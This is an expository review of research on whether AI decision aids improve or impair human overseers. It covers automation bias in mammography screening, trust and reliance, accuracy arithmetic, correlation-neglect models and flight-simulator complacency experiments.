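# Do complex AI decision aids make human overseers better or worse at their job?

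## What a decision aid does for an overseer, and how performance is measured

A decision aid is a system that gives a person an alert, a recommendation, a piece of evidence or an explanation, and leaves the final decision to that person. The person, called the overseer here and mostly "operator" in older studies, monitors an automated system or checks its output, and can overrule it. Decision aids are used in cockpits, control rooms and hospitals, and more recently by people who check text and code from language models. Whether an overseer does the job better with an aid than without one depends on the task, the aid and, more than one might expect, how the researcher defines doing the job better.

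In breast screening, for example, a radiologist looks at a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, and decides whether to call the woman back for more tests. AI software analyses the same images, outlines each region that looks suspicious and puts a score beside it. The radiologist is the overseer and the software is the aid. The radiologist still decides whom to recall, and may ignore an outline or recall a woman whose images have none.

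*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when the software is wrong. Ten readers from the NHS Breast Screening Programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 cases without AI and the same 60 with it six weeks later. The researchers deliberately made nearly half the set AI errors: 14 cancers the software missed and 14 healthy cases it marked as suspicious. On the missed cancers, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers a reader catches) fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. On the falsely marked healthy cases, their specificity (the share of healthy cases a reader clears) rose from 21% to 39%.

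The rise looks odd because the aid was wrong on those cases too. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reproduces one healthy mammogram on which the AI placed three false marks, with scores of 35, 35 and 10 out of 100. Six of the ten readers wrongly marked a region on it without AI, but only two did with AI. Perhaps the low scores reassured them. But every reader did the unaided round first, so they may simply have become less willing to recall anyone by the second round, which would explain both the rise and the fall in sensitivity. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) quotes the researchers' own explanation, that readers searched less when the software failed to highlight the right area. The eye-tracking data weakly support this. Readers made 0.44 fixations per second on the missed cancers instead of 0.47, a small change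 compared with the fall in sensitivity. The study also used only one vendor's software, and its readers had little experience with AI.

Mammogram readers can do better overall with AI even if they do worse on the cancers it misses. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), Gommers, Verboom and colleagues found that readers did better on average with AI than without it. Suppose, for illustration, that an aid misses one cancer in ten and lowers its readers' sensitivity on those cancers by 32 percentage points. That lowers their sensitivity over all cancers by 3.2 points, and a gain of less than 4 points on the other nine-tenths would make up for it.

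### Monitoring a system and judging cases

The word "oversight" covers two jobs, and authors often move between them without saying so.

In monitoring, a system runs by itself and is usually correct, and the overseer has to notice when it fails and step in. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) recounts how the cruise ship Royal Majesty drifted off course and ran aground after its automated navigation malfunctioned and the crew did not intervene. The usual aid for this kind of work is an alarm. Nothing forces the overseer to make a decision, and doing nothing in effect accepts the system's output. Long stretches may also pass without a failure, which is part of the problem Lisanne Bainbridge described in "Ironies of Automation" (1983).

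In case-by-case judgement, cases arrive one at a time and each needs an answer. The aid offers an answer or evidence for one, and the aid is what the overseer has to check.

Researchers also measure the two jobs differently. They score monitors on whether, and how fast, they notice a failure, sometimes a single one after a long run of correct operation. They score case judges on accuracy over dozens of cases, so a finding about one job is only a hint about the other. Mammogram software combines elements of both jobs. An outline is advice on a case, but the absence of an outline works like an alarm that has not gone off, and the readers in the NHS experiment performed worse when there was no outline.

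Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define human oversight as a deliberate activity in which people monitor an AI system's operation and output, and intervene when they judge that a risk requires it. This definition is broad enough to cover both jobs. They also distinguish oversight by time scale. A radiologist who corrects an AI-generated report for one patient does real-time oversight. A designer who watches for a gradual decline in the system's accuracy over many patients, and eventually retrains it, does systemic oversight. One hospital may need several overseers with different aids. In their example of software that looks for bleeding in head CT scans, the radiologist sees highlighted regions and a probability score, while a senior colleague audits the diagnoses with separate software that flags possible mistakes. The mammogram experiments test only real-time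 oversight.

### Trust, reliance and the ways they go wrong

Six terms recur throughout the literature.

- Trust is the overseer's attitude towards the aid, which researchers usually measure with a questionnaire. A radiologist who rates the software as dependable trusts it.
- Reliance is what the overseer does with the aid: accepts its output, or leaves it unchecked. A radiologist who clears a mammogram because it carries no outline relies on the software.
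- Over-reliance means accepting the aid's output when it is wrong, as when a reader recalls a healthy woman only because of a false mark.
- Under-reliance, or disuse, means rejecting or ignoring the aid's output when it is right. A reader who dismisses a correct mark on a cancer under-relies.
- Complacency means checking an automated system less often than its failures warrant. A ship's officer who compares the automated position with a second source once a day, when the system can fail within an hour, is complacent.
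- Automation bias means following an aid's wrong advice, or missing a problem because the aid did not flag it. A reader who passes over an unmarked cancer that she would have found alone shows it.

Complacency refers to inadequate checking, which can lead to the mistakes called automation bias, but papers distinguish the two terms differently. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation* (2015), tie automation bias to incorrect advice and complacency to missing advice, so the passed-over cancer would be a case of complacency. Parasuraman and Manzey, in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), reviewed the two together because earlier work had treated them as separate and independent. They found that complacency arises when people have several tasks at once and manual work competes with the automated task for their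 attention. Because usage varies, it helps to check which kind of error participants made when a paper reports "automation bias".

In an experiment, people can rely far too heavily on a decision aid. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a study in which Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust in the system, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. These figures show how strongly the suggestions influenced the radiologists, but not how much harm the wrong ones did, because they don't include the same radiologists' accuracy without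 advice.

Lee and See argue that "trust is an attitude and reliance is a behavior", so a high score on a trust questionnaire does not necessarily mean that people will follow the aid. They define trust as the attitude that an agent, human or automated, will help a person achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. In their account, beliefs about the aid shape this attitude, the attitude shapes an intention to rely on the aid, and the intention becomes behaviour only if circumstances allow. An operator may trust an automated controller but leave it off because there is no time to engage it, or because engaging it takes more effort than it saves. Workload and self-confidence also affect reliance. A clerk with a long queue may accept the output of an aid she thinks is poor, and an expert may override an aid he trusts because he trusts himself more.

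A study that measures only trust cannot show who catches errors, and low trust is not the same as good judgement. Lee and See call trust well calibrated when it matches what the automation can do. They call trust that exceeds this capability overtrust, and trust that falls short of it distrust. They also describe poor resolution, in which large differences in capability produce only small differences in trust. An overseer with poor resolution might have about the right level of trust on average but trust the aid almost equally on the cases it handles well and the cases it handles badly.

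### Three yardsticks for performance

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) distinguish two comparisons that many papers conflate. Augmentation means the person with the aid performs better than the person alone. Synergy, which many papers call complementarity, means the person with the aid performs better than either the person or the AI alone. Their meta-analysis of 106 experiments found augmentation but not synergy on average.

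Two of the tasks they discuss come from the same research group, with the same interface, the same pool of participants and an AI of the same accuracy:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI | Augmentation? | Synergy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | Yes | No |
| Classifying bird images | 81% | 73% | 90% | Yes | Yes |

Whether the hotel result is a success depends on the comparison. The aid raised people's accuracy by 14 points, but the AI alone would have scored 4 points higher than people using it. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are weaker than the AI at a task are also poor at knowing when to overrule it. The accuracy figures alone cannot confirm this.

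Neither comparison gives the third yardstick, the share of the aid's errors that the overseer catches, and for safety this is often the number that matters most. A little algebra shows why it needs its own measurement. Let *a* be the AI's accuracy, *c* the share of its errors that the overseer puts right, and *u* the share of its correct outputs that the overseer spoils. Then:

accuracy of person with AI = *a*(1 − *u*) + (1 − *a*)*c*

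The pair beats the AI alone only when (1 − *a*)*c* is larger than *au*, meaning the overseer corrects more outputs than she spoils. An AI that is 73% accurate produces about 2.7 times as many correct outputs as errors, so a one-point rise in *u* lowers the pair's accuracy about 2.7 times as much as a one-point rise in *c* raises it. The 69% on the hotel reviews fits overseers who caught none of the AI's errors and spoiled about one correct output in 18. It fits equally well overseers who caught half of the errors and spoiled about a quarter of the correct outputs. These two groups would perform very differently in a safety check, but their overall accuracy is the same. The bird result is more informative, because the participants could reach 90% only by correcting at least 63% of the AI's errors.

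A catch rate alone can also mislead. An overseer who rejects everything catches every error, so a fair report includes the rate of needless overrides. The catch rate also needs to be compared with a baseline. Of the 14 cancers that the mammogram software missed, the software alone catches none by definition. Readers using the software caught 39%, which is better than the software alone but much worse than the 71% that the same readers caught without it.

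The right measure depends on which alternatives are available. Vaccaro and colleagues accept augmentation as a sensible measure where law, ethics or safety rules out full automation. Where the AI could do the job alone, synergy is the stricter and more relevant test. Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe, rather than by accuracy. The difference matters when an accuracy score counts a missed cancer and an unnecessary recall as equal mistakes.

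Some public disagreements are partly about how to measure performance. Pesapane's *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* contrasts two studies that the journal *Radiology* published seven days apart in July 2026. One was the study by Taib and colleagues. In the other, AI raised the cancer detection rate of general radiologists towards that of breast specialists. Pesapane, a breast radiologist, thinks the human reader explains the difference between the results. The choice of cases probably explains a good deal of it too, because the fall from 71% to 39% counts only cancers that the AI missed, whereas an overall detection rate also includes the cancers that it marked correctly.

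### What "complex" can mean

A claim that complexity helps or hurts overseers may refer to the task, to the aid or to the screen.

Task complexity is how much the overseer must observe, remember and combine to judge a case or notice a failure. A mammogram reader has to compare two views of each breast. Someone who watches a single gauge for a reading above a fixed line has a much simpler task.

In most of the experiments, an aid's complexity means its degree of automation, or how much of the task it takes over, from gathering information to choosing and carrying out the action. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* describes three ways to use the same sort of software. It can assist a radiologist reading the images, sort examinations into groups by expected cancer prevalence before anyone reads them, or replace one of the two radiologists who would otherwise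 read each case. The work left to people differs across these uses, even if the algorithm is the same.

Display complexity is how much the aid shows the overseer, from a single light to a set of outlines with scores, a heatmap and a paragraph of explanation. In the NHS experiment, AuntMinnie reports, median reading time rose from 25 seconds for cases with no marks to 34 seconds for cases with four or more. Extra marks may take time to deal with. Images with many marks may also have been harder to read, in which case some of the nine-second difference was due to the images rather than the display.

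The three can vary separately. The operator of an enormous chemical plant may have only a plain alarm, while someone answering an easy yes-or-no question may have a crowded panel of scores and charts. An experiment that adds an explanation to the screen changes the display, so it provides little evidence about what happens when the aid takes over more of the decision.

### Why the answer matters in practice

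Organisations and legislators use human overseers as a safeguard, often the last one, against the errors of automated systems. If an aid makes overseers less likely to catch those errors, it weakens the safeguard in the cases where the system fails. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do so.

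*Article 14* of the EU AI Act, as published by the European Commission, requires providers to supply high-risk AI systems in a form that enables overseers to remain aware of automation bias and to disregard, override or reverse the output. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that this is the only psychological bias the Act mentions. They also see a mismatch, because the provider must enable awareness of the bias, but the organisation that uses the system controls several of its causes, such as workload and the working environment.

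Awareness is not one of the measures above, and Article 14 sets no minimum catch rate for overseers. Laux and Ruschemeier see a risk that providers will treat the duty as mere notification. They also see the opposite risk, that warnings lead overseers to discount good output. The needless overrides would then harm the organisation using the system, and might also harm the people whose cases it decides.

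## Theory: when an aid should help and when it should hurt

A warning that makes overseers more suspicious of an aid should lead them to catch more of its errors but also reject more of its correct outputs. Which effect matters more can partly be calculated, most simply when a case has only two possible answers, so that rejecting one means giving the other.

### Arithmetic for a two-option task

Let *a* be the probability that the aid is right, *p* the probability that the overseer accepts a right answer, and *q* the probability that she overturns a wrong one. Then:

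accuracy = *a*·*p* + (1 − *a*)·*q*

This is the earlier formula for a person with an AI, with *p* in place of 1 − *u* and *q* in place of *c*. In this notation, the condition for beating the aid alone, that she corrects more answers than she spoils, is:

(1 − *a*)·*q* > *a*·(1 − *p*)

In an invented example, an aid is 90% accurate and a person without it is 75% accurate. Two overseers use the aid, one who trusts it and one who distrusts it.

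| | Trusting overseer | Distrustful overseer |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts right answers (*p*) | 97% | 85% |
| Overturns wrong answers (*q*) | 40% | 70% |
| Accuracy | 91.3% | 83.5% |
| Wrong overrides per 1,000 cases | 27 | 135 |
| Missed errors per 1,000 cases | 60 | 30 |

Both overseers do better than a person without the aid, but only the trusting one does better than the aid alone. The aid gives nine right answers for every wrong one, so to improve on it, an overseer has to be more than nine times as likely to overturn a wrong answer as a right one. The trusting overseer is about 13 times as likely, and the distrustful one is less than five times as likely.

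The distrustful overseer still catches far more errors. She misses 30 fewer but makes 108 more wrong overrides, so she is preferable only if a missed error does more than 3.6 times as much harm as a wrong override. Even in safety work, a wrong override can be the worse mistake, as when a radiologist dismisses a correct mark on a cancer.

The balance also depends on the aid's accuracy. With the same *p* and *q*, the distrustful overseer is the more accurate of the two only if the aid is right less than about 71% of the time. The more accurate the aid, the fewer right answers an overseer can reject before doing worse than the aid alone. For an overseer who catches 70% of errors, the limit is 7.8% of the right answers from a 90% accurate aid, but only 0.7% of those from a 99% accurate one.

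Overseers who distrust an aid but can't tell which of its answers are wrong will lower its accuracy. Someone who overrides one answer in ten at random brings a 90% accurate aid down to 82%. Someone who accepts every answer scores 90% but catches none of the aid's errors. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) describes such users as merely complying with the system, however good their results.

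### What the overseer would have answered alone

The values of *p* and *q* depend partly on what the overseer knows without the aid. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) sorts the cases in which a person's first answer differs from the aid's advice into four outcomes. She may keep a right answer against wrong advice or give it up, and she may drop a wrong answer for right advice or cling to it. If she never changes an answer that the aid agrees with, then:

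*p* = *h*₁ + (1 − *h*₁)·*s*

*q* = *h*₀·*k*

Here *h*₁ is her unaided accuracy on the cases the aid gets right, and *h*₀ is her unaided accuracy on the cases it gets wrong. She switches from a wrong answer to right advice at rate *s*, and keeps a right answer against wrong advice at rate *k*.

In the invented example, suppose the aid's errors are independent of the overseer's, so that *h*₁ and *h*₀ are both 75%. The trusting overseer takes right advice in 88% of the cases where she needs it, but gives up a right answer in 47% of the cases where the advice is wrong. For the distrustful overseer, the figures are 40% and 7%.

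Now suppose the person and the aid find the same cases hard. Her unaided accuracy might be 80% where the aid is right and only 30% where it is wrong, which still averages 75%. Even if she always kept her own answer, *q* could not rise above 30%, so neither overseer in the table could exist. She can exceed this limit only if the aid makes her think again, for example by showing evidence that she can see is weak.

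### The value of the aid's information and the cost of misusing it

Shared blind spots are one sign that a person and an aid draw on the same information. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, start from this overlap. They measure performance by expected loss, the average cost of a person's decisions, and prove that for squared error and a family of related measures:

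gain from assistance = value of the AI's information − behavioural penalty

The value term is the improvement an ideal decision-maker would gain by adding the AI's output to what the person already knows. The penalty is the average distance between the ideal decisions and the ones the person actually makes. Assistance does harm when the penalty is larger than the value. It can never harm the ideal decision-maker, who ignores the output when it adds nothing. These two terms don't explain how people misuse an aid, but they separate two quantities that an accuracy score combines.

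The value term can differ greatly from the AI's own accuracy. In an example from Amin and colleagues, a disease affects 0.1% of patients, and a physician and an AI each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. Considered alone, a flag from either one means only a 6.5% chance of disease, perhaps too low to justify treatment. If both flag the patient based on separate evidence, the chance is 83.1%, so the two together are very useful even though either may be useless alone.

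If instead both flags come from the same shadow on the same X-ray, so that the AI flags whatever the physician flags, the second flag adds nothing and the chance stays at 6.5%. A physician who combines the flags as if they were separate evidence will still arrive at 83.1%. Treating the AI's view as independent of one's own when both rest on the same information is called correlation neglect. Economists have found it in laboratory studies of how people form beliefs, and there were signs of it among professionals in a radiology experiment, covered with the other advice experiments below.

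To work out when the mistake does net harm, Amin and colleagues imagine a pool of cues, small pieces of evidence about a quantity that the person has to estimate. The overlap, *λ*, is the share of the AI's cues that the person already has. Precision, the inverse of variance, measures how much a source knows. Let *τ*₀ be the precision of what everyone knows beforehand, *τ*H that of the person's own evidence, and *τ*A that of the AI's. The person knows how good each source is but ignores the overlap. Her expected squared error is:

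without the AI: 1/(*τ*₀ + *τ*H)

with the AI: 1/*T* + 2*λτ*A/*T*², where *T* = *τ*₀ + *τ*H + *τ*A

The term 1/*T* is the error she would have if the sources were independent, and the rest is the error added by their overlap. Comparing the two lines shows that the AI makes her worse when *λ* is above one half and *τ*A is below (*τ*₀ + *τ*H)(2*λ* − 1). In other words, the AI hurts when it is weak and mostly repeats what she already knows.

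At a second threshold, the AI alone starts to beat the person using it. The table gives both thresholds for three levels of overlap, with *τ*₀ and *τ*H set to 1, so an AI precision of 1 matches the person's.

| Overlap | Person alone is best | Person with AI is best | AI alone is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | never | AI precision below 1.55 | above 1.55 |
| 0.67 | AI precision below 0.68 | 0.68 to 1.10 | above 1.10 |
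| 0.85 | AI precision below 1 | never | above 1 |

In this model, a good enough AI always performs better alone than with a person who neglects correlation. Amin and colleagues therefore call automation inevitable, but this holds only if people never learn to use the AI better. An ideal user working with the AI would never do worse than the AI alone.

Under the formula, the aid can raise the person's expected squared error by at most 12.5%, whatever the overlap. That limit applies to the average over all cases, and the loss can be much larger on the few cases in which the aid is badly wrong.

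The model doesn't include task complexity directly, but complexity can affect overlap. If an AI draws its cues at random from a fixed pool, the expected overlap equals the fraction of the pool that the person already has. A task with far more evidence than one person can take in should therefore have low overlap, and an aid should help most there. But this assumes that the person receives everything the AI's evidence implies and knows how precise that evidence is, which looks least plausible for complex tasks.

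### When distrust protects and when it costs

In a follow-up for two-option tasks, *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026) introduce a weight, *β*, that the person puts on the AI's evidence before adding it to her own. At *β* = 1 she gives it full weight, and below 1 she undertrusts it. They call *β* "trust", but it describes what the person does with the advice, so it is closer to reliance as defined above.

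An AI can harm a person who neglects correlation and gives it weight *β* only if the overlap exceeds 1 − *β*/2, so giving it less weight makes harm possible in fewer cases. At an overlap of 0.9, an AI helps someone who gives it full weight only if it has more than 80% as much evidence as she does, but the threshold falls to 60% for someone who gives it half weight. The disadvantage of giving less weight appears with stronger AIs. At an overlap of 0.5, the AI alone outperforms the half-weight user once it has 1.41 times her evidence, but it needs 1.62 times to outperform the full-weight user.

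So distrust helps when a weak aid repeats what the overseer already knows, but it wastes information when a strong aid adds something new. Distrusting a weak aid may protect the overseer only slightly. Suppose a person is 76.0% accurate alone, and an AI holds 40% as much evidence as she does, with an overlap of 0.9. By Kong and colleagues' formula, she is 75.2% accurate if she gives the AI full weight and 75.9% accurate if she gives it half.

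They also used real data to estimate how much weight people give the AI. In the ChatBench experiment, online workers answered multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then with a reply from one of two language models, GPT-4o or Llama-3.1-8b. Over 2,199 paired answers, accuracy rose from 61.2% to 82.4%, but the workers gave the AI only about a quarter of the weight that an ideal user would. With GPT-4o they scored 85.1%, while the model alone would have scored 88.4%. With the weaker Llama model they scored 79.5%, compared with 78.7% for the model alone, a difference that chance could explain.

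Workers trusted the stronger model, GPT-4o, too little, and this lowered their accuracy. When they disagreed with it, they followed it 70% of the time. A simulated rule that picked whichever answer was more likely to be right followed it 92% of the time and raised accuracy by 2.6 points. With Llama, the same rule did 1.4 points worse than the workers. Kong and colleagues think the rule did worse because it could not read the model's reply and judge its reasoning, as the workers could.

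These data hardly test the prediction of harm. The estimated overlaps were 0.07 for GPT-4o and 0.13 for Llama, and at the weight these workers used, the aid would do harm only if the overlap were above 0.86. The data also rule out complete correlation neglect, but they don't show how much the workers neglected the correlation. Results from two older models and a set of exam questions are weak evidence about experts who look at the same image as their software, where one would expect high overlap.

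### Bainbridge: automation leaves the hard parts and removes the practice

All of this assumes that the overseer's own knowledge is fixed, but Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that automation erodes it. She wrote mainly about control rooms in process plants, with some examples from the flight deck. Designers automate what they know how to automate and leave the rest to operators, who have to monitor the automatic system and take over when it fails. Both tasks are hard for operators who no longer run the plant themselves.

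Taking over from an automated system requires manual skill, which fades without use. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level with a few smooth actions, whereas a novice makes it swing above and below the target. After a long period of monitoring, the expert may perform like the novice. The expert then can't easily tell whether a swinging gauge is caused by a fault in the plant or by their own clumsy correction.

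The operator's knowledge of the plant fades too, because people most easily remember what they use often. He also lacks a picture of what the plant is doing at that moment. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build up this picture. In a sudden failure, the operator has no time to do so. He must also take unusual actions, and he needs to be more skilled than average.

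Monitoring is no easier. Bainbridge cited vigilance research to argue that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happens on it. An alarm can alert operators to problems, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, since people can copy figures without taking them in. Automatic control can also hide a fault by compensating for it until the fault is too large to correct.

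She thought the worst case was a computer that designers installed because it makes better decisions than people. The operator cannot check such decisions in real time. He can only decide whether they look acceptable, using the same judgement that the designers considered inadequate.

This implies that the better automation works, the less practice its operators get. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful systems may need the greatest investment in training. She also worried that the first automated plants relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations of operators would lack.

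She argued that more complex plants are harder for operators to take over, because there is more to know about their current state. But she also cited work by Ephrath and Young in which people controlled a single loop better by hand, while an autopilot improved control in the complex environment of a cockpit simulator. She inferred that aids are most useful when the workload is high.

She wrote little about trust, but two of her remarks bear on it. She advised against making a system fail more often just to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. She also described a study by Ephrath in which performance got worse with a computer aid, because the operators still made the decisions themselves and checking the computer added to their work. The accuracy formula doesn't account for this extra work. An overseer who redoes everything may have an excellent *q* but no time left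 for the rest of her job.

Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, interpret Bainbridge's "irony" as a solution that makes a problem worse. Bainbridge herself concluded only that automating a process does not necessarily remove the difficulties. She ran no experiment of her own, and her argument is strongest for people who must take over a running process. It applies less directly to a radiologist who still reads every image, unless the software leads her to read them less carefully.

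### Parasuraman and Manzey: attention goes where it is needed

In the simulator experiments of the next section, people miss failures within a single session, too soon for their skills to have faded. Parasuraman and Manzey, in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, attribute such misses to how people divide their attention. An overseer with several jobs cannot watch everything, and her manual tasks need her constantly, while checking a reliable automated system almost always turns up nothing wrong. She therefore checks it less and less, and is busy with her other tasks when it fails.

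The same account covers both forms of automation bias: missing problems (omission errors) and following wrong advice (commission errors). Evidence against a wrong recommendation may be on the screen, but the overseer doesn't give it enough attention to notice the conflict. Bainbridge similarly describes operators who copy figures into a log without taking them in.

Overseers are often right to check a reliable system less. Suppose a check takes five seconds and finds a failure once in 10,000 times. The check is worthwhile only if catching that failure saves more than 50,000 seconds, or about 14 hours, of other work. An error in a ship's position is plainly serious enough to justify that much checking, unlike a misprinted label. Whether a low rate of checking is complacent therefore depends on the failure rate and the stakes, so a study that reports only missed failures has not shown that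 the overseer divided her attention badly.

On this account, an overseer who trusts the system less should check it more, catch more failures and do worse at her other tasks. Complexity should hurt when it adds work that competes for her attention. An operator with nothing else to do should show little complacency, although Bainbridge's half-hour limit on vigilance would still apply. The account also implies that a very reliable aid will do badly on the third yardstick, the share of its errors that overseers catch, even if it does very well on the other two.

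Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency in both experts and beginners, and concluded that simple practice does not overcome it. They also concluded that automation bias affects teams as well as individuals, and that training and instructions do not prevent it. This is compatible with Bainbridge's call for more training, because she wanted operators to rehearse taking over. An operator with that training may still notice a failure late, even if he then handles it skilfully.

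An observation that Bainbridge quotes from Sinaiko fits the attention account less well. Sinaiko reported in 1972 that people let a computer do most of the task assignment when loads were light, and overrode it much more often when loads were heavy. Overriding is not the same as checking, and a busy person may take back the task she cares about while neglecting the others. Still, the observation is a reason to doubt that busier overseers always rely more on their aids.

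### What theory cannot settle

None of these accounts gives the real values of *p* and *q*. More distrust very likely raises *q* and lowers *p*, but only an experiment can show whether the trade is 30 points for 12, as in the invented example, or 5 points for 20. A change to the aid might also improve both, by helping the overseer tell good outputs from bad, or worsen both, by confusing her.

A single figure for reliance isn't enough either, because people can follow an aid equally often and score very differently. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) considers an aid that is right two-thirds of the time and people who follow it two-thirds of the time. They score 100% if they reject exactly its wrong answers, but 33.3% if they reject only right ones.

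Researchers therefore usually look at the cases where the person and the AI disagree, which is how *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) defines reliance. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) splits these cases by whether the AI was right. Its over-reliance score is the rate at which people switch to wrong advice, which is 1 − *k* in the notation above, not 1 − *q*. These two rates can differ greatly. If overseers working alone would correctly answer only 30% of the cases the aid gets wrong, and they give up 7% of those correct answers when they see its advice, their over-reliance score is only 7%, but they still miss 72% of the aid's errors.

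How researchers obtain the first answer also matters. Where participants answered before seeing the advice, *Beyond AI advice* (2026) counts how often they switched. Where they didn't, it estimates switching by comparing their decisions with those of a control group without AI. Asking for an answer first measures switching more directly, but it also makes people examine the case before the aid can influence them, which many real overseers never do. In monitoring, there is usually no first answer to record.

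## Simulator experiments on trust, task complexity and missed failures

Researchers test how well people monitor a system by planting failures in the automation and counting how many the overseer catches. Much of this work uses one kind of desktop flight simulation, in which the participant flies by hand while an automated system monitors the gauges and occasionally misses a problem.

*The Relationship of Self-Efficacy and Complacency in Pilot-Automation Interaction* (Prinzel, 2002) describes NASA's version in detail. The participant uses a joystick to keep a drifting circle on a cross, and switches fuel pumps on and off to hold two tanks near 2,500 gallons as they drain. The screen also shows four engine gauges, whose pointers normally hover around the centre. In each ten-minute block, a pointer moves off centre 16 times. The automated monitor usually detects the malfunction, and a red light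 comes on for the four seconds the monitor takes to correct it. When the monitor fails, the red light stays off and a green "OK" light stays on. The participant then has ten seconds to press the right key. If she doesn't, the gauge resets itself, and she may never learn that she missed anything.

Real warning systems can fail in the same silent way. In 1987 a Northwest Airlines plane crashed just after take-off from Detroit, killing 154 people. The crew had not set the wing flaps and slats for take-off, and the system that should have warned them was not working. Investigators blamed the crew for not using the taxi checklist and cited the warning system as a contributing factor. Prinzel attributes the accident partly to complacent reliance on automation. We can't tell from one accident whether a more suspicious crew would have used the checklist, but an experiment can at least change the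 automation's reliability while keeping everything else the same.

In these experiments, reliability is the share of malfunctions that the automated monitor catches. High reliability is usually 87.5%, or 14 of the 16 malfunctions in each block, which leaves two for the participant to catch. Low reliability is usually 56.25%, or 9 of 16, which leaves seven.

### Complacency when people have several tasks

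In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) reported two experiments with 40 participants and four 30-minute sessions. The reliability of an automated monitor stayed constant for some participants, at either a high or a low level, and alternated between the two levels every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, participants whose monitor had constant reliability were detecting substantially fewer of its failures than the others. Parasuraman and colleagues called this the first empirical evidence that complacency affects performance.

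Whether the monitor's reliability stayed constant seems to have mattered more than how high it was. According to Prinzel, people whose monitor was constantly poor did as badly as people whose monitor was constantly good. The rarity of failures does not easily explain this. At the settings Prinzel gives, the constantly poor monitor failed seven times per block and the alternating one four and a half times on average, yet people with the constantly poor monitor noticed a smaller share of the failures.

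This result also doesn't fit well with the simple idea that people watch a bad system closely and relax with a good one. Prinzel suggests that people form an impression of the automation early and then stop questioning it, which the psychologist Ellen Langer called premature cognitive commitment. A change in reliability might prompt them to look again. The experiment shows that alternating reliability helped, but it doesn't establish that this was the reason.

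Complacency appeared only when participants also had to do a tracking task and manage fuel. When watching the gauges was their only task, they detected failures very efficiently, and the monitor's reliability made no difference. So the failures were easy enough to see when participants had no other task, which fits the attention account described above.

An earlier experiment by Thackray and Touchstone, which Prinzel recounts, supports the same conclusion. Participants directed simulated air traffic for two hours, some with an aid that advised on possible collisions. The aid failed once early in the session and once late. Participants responded slowly to the first failure and faster to the second. Parasuraman and colleagues attributed the lack of complacency to the short session and the single monitoring task. The single task is the more convincing explanation, because complacency appeared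 after only 20 minutes in Parasuraman and colleagues' own experiment.

In 1997, Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman put the gauges in the centre of the screen to test whether participants had missed failures because the gauges were in a corner. Prinzel reports that people still monitored poorly when the automation's reliability was constant and well when it varied. An earlier paper by the same three researchers, *Individual Differences in Monitoring Failures of Automation*, found the same difference in 24 non-pilots. These repetitions are reassuring, but they come from one small group of researchers using nearly the same tasks.

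None of these monitors was as reliable as real cockpit systems. Even at the high-reliability setting, the automation failed 12 times an hour, so participants had regular chances to learn that it was fallible. A pilot might go years without seeing a given system fail.

### Bailey and Scerbo's test of harder monitoring and realistic reliability

Bailey's doctoral dissertation, *The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity on Monitoring* (2004), is the most direct test of trust and task complexity together. Bailey and his supervisor, Mark Scerbo, later published the work as an article, *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems* (2007).

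In both of Bailey's experiments, participants flew a simulated aircraft by hand and monitored displays for failures. Some of the monitoring tasks were more mentally demanding than others. Bailey varied the reliability of the automation, including levels he considered realistic, and asked participants how much they trusted it. He also tested whether they could detect a single automation failure over three sessions.

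A single failure imitates real work better than two every ten minutes, because each failure that people notice makes them more alert. Thackray and Touchstone's participants responded faster to the second failure. Research that Prinzel summarises also found that trust often drops after a malfunction, then recovers if no other follows. But a single failure gives only one result per participant, noticed or missed. If 40 people each have an even chance of noticing, the share who do will typically differ from one half by about 8 percentage points through luck alone.

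Participants monitored less well when the automation was more reliable, and their monitoring was severely impaired at realistic levels of reliability. They also did worse on the more demanding monitoring tasks. Bailey describes complexity as one of the most important influences on monitoring performance.

Participants' monitoring also kept getting worse with experience when the system was highly reliable or the task was demanding. Repeated checks that found nothing may have taught them that checking was a waste of time, or they may have become bored or tired. In either case, a half-hour experiment probably underestimates the problem in a job that lasts for years.

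Complexity could make overseers miss more failures in two ways. A demanding display takes longer to check, so a busy overseer may check it less often. Failures may also be harder to recognise when the overseer does look. More time would help with the first problem, while a clearer display would help more with the second. Researchers can't tell the two problems apart from a detection score alone.

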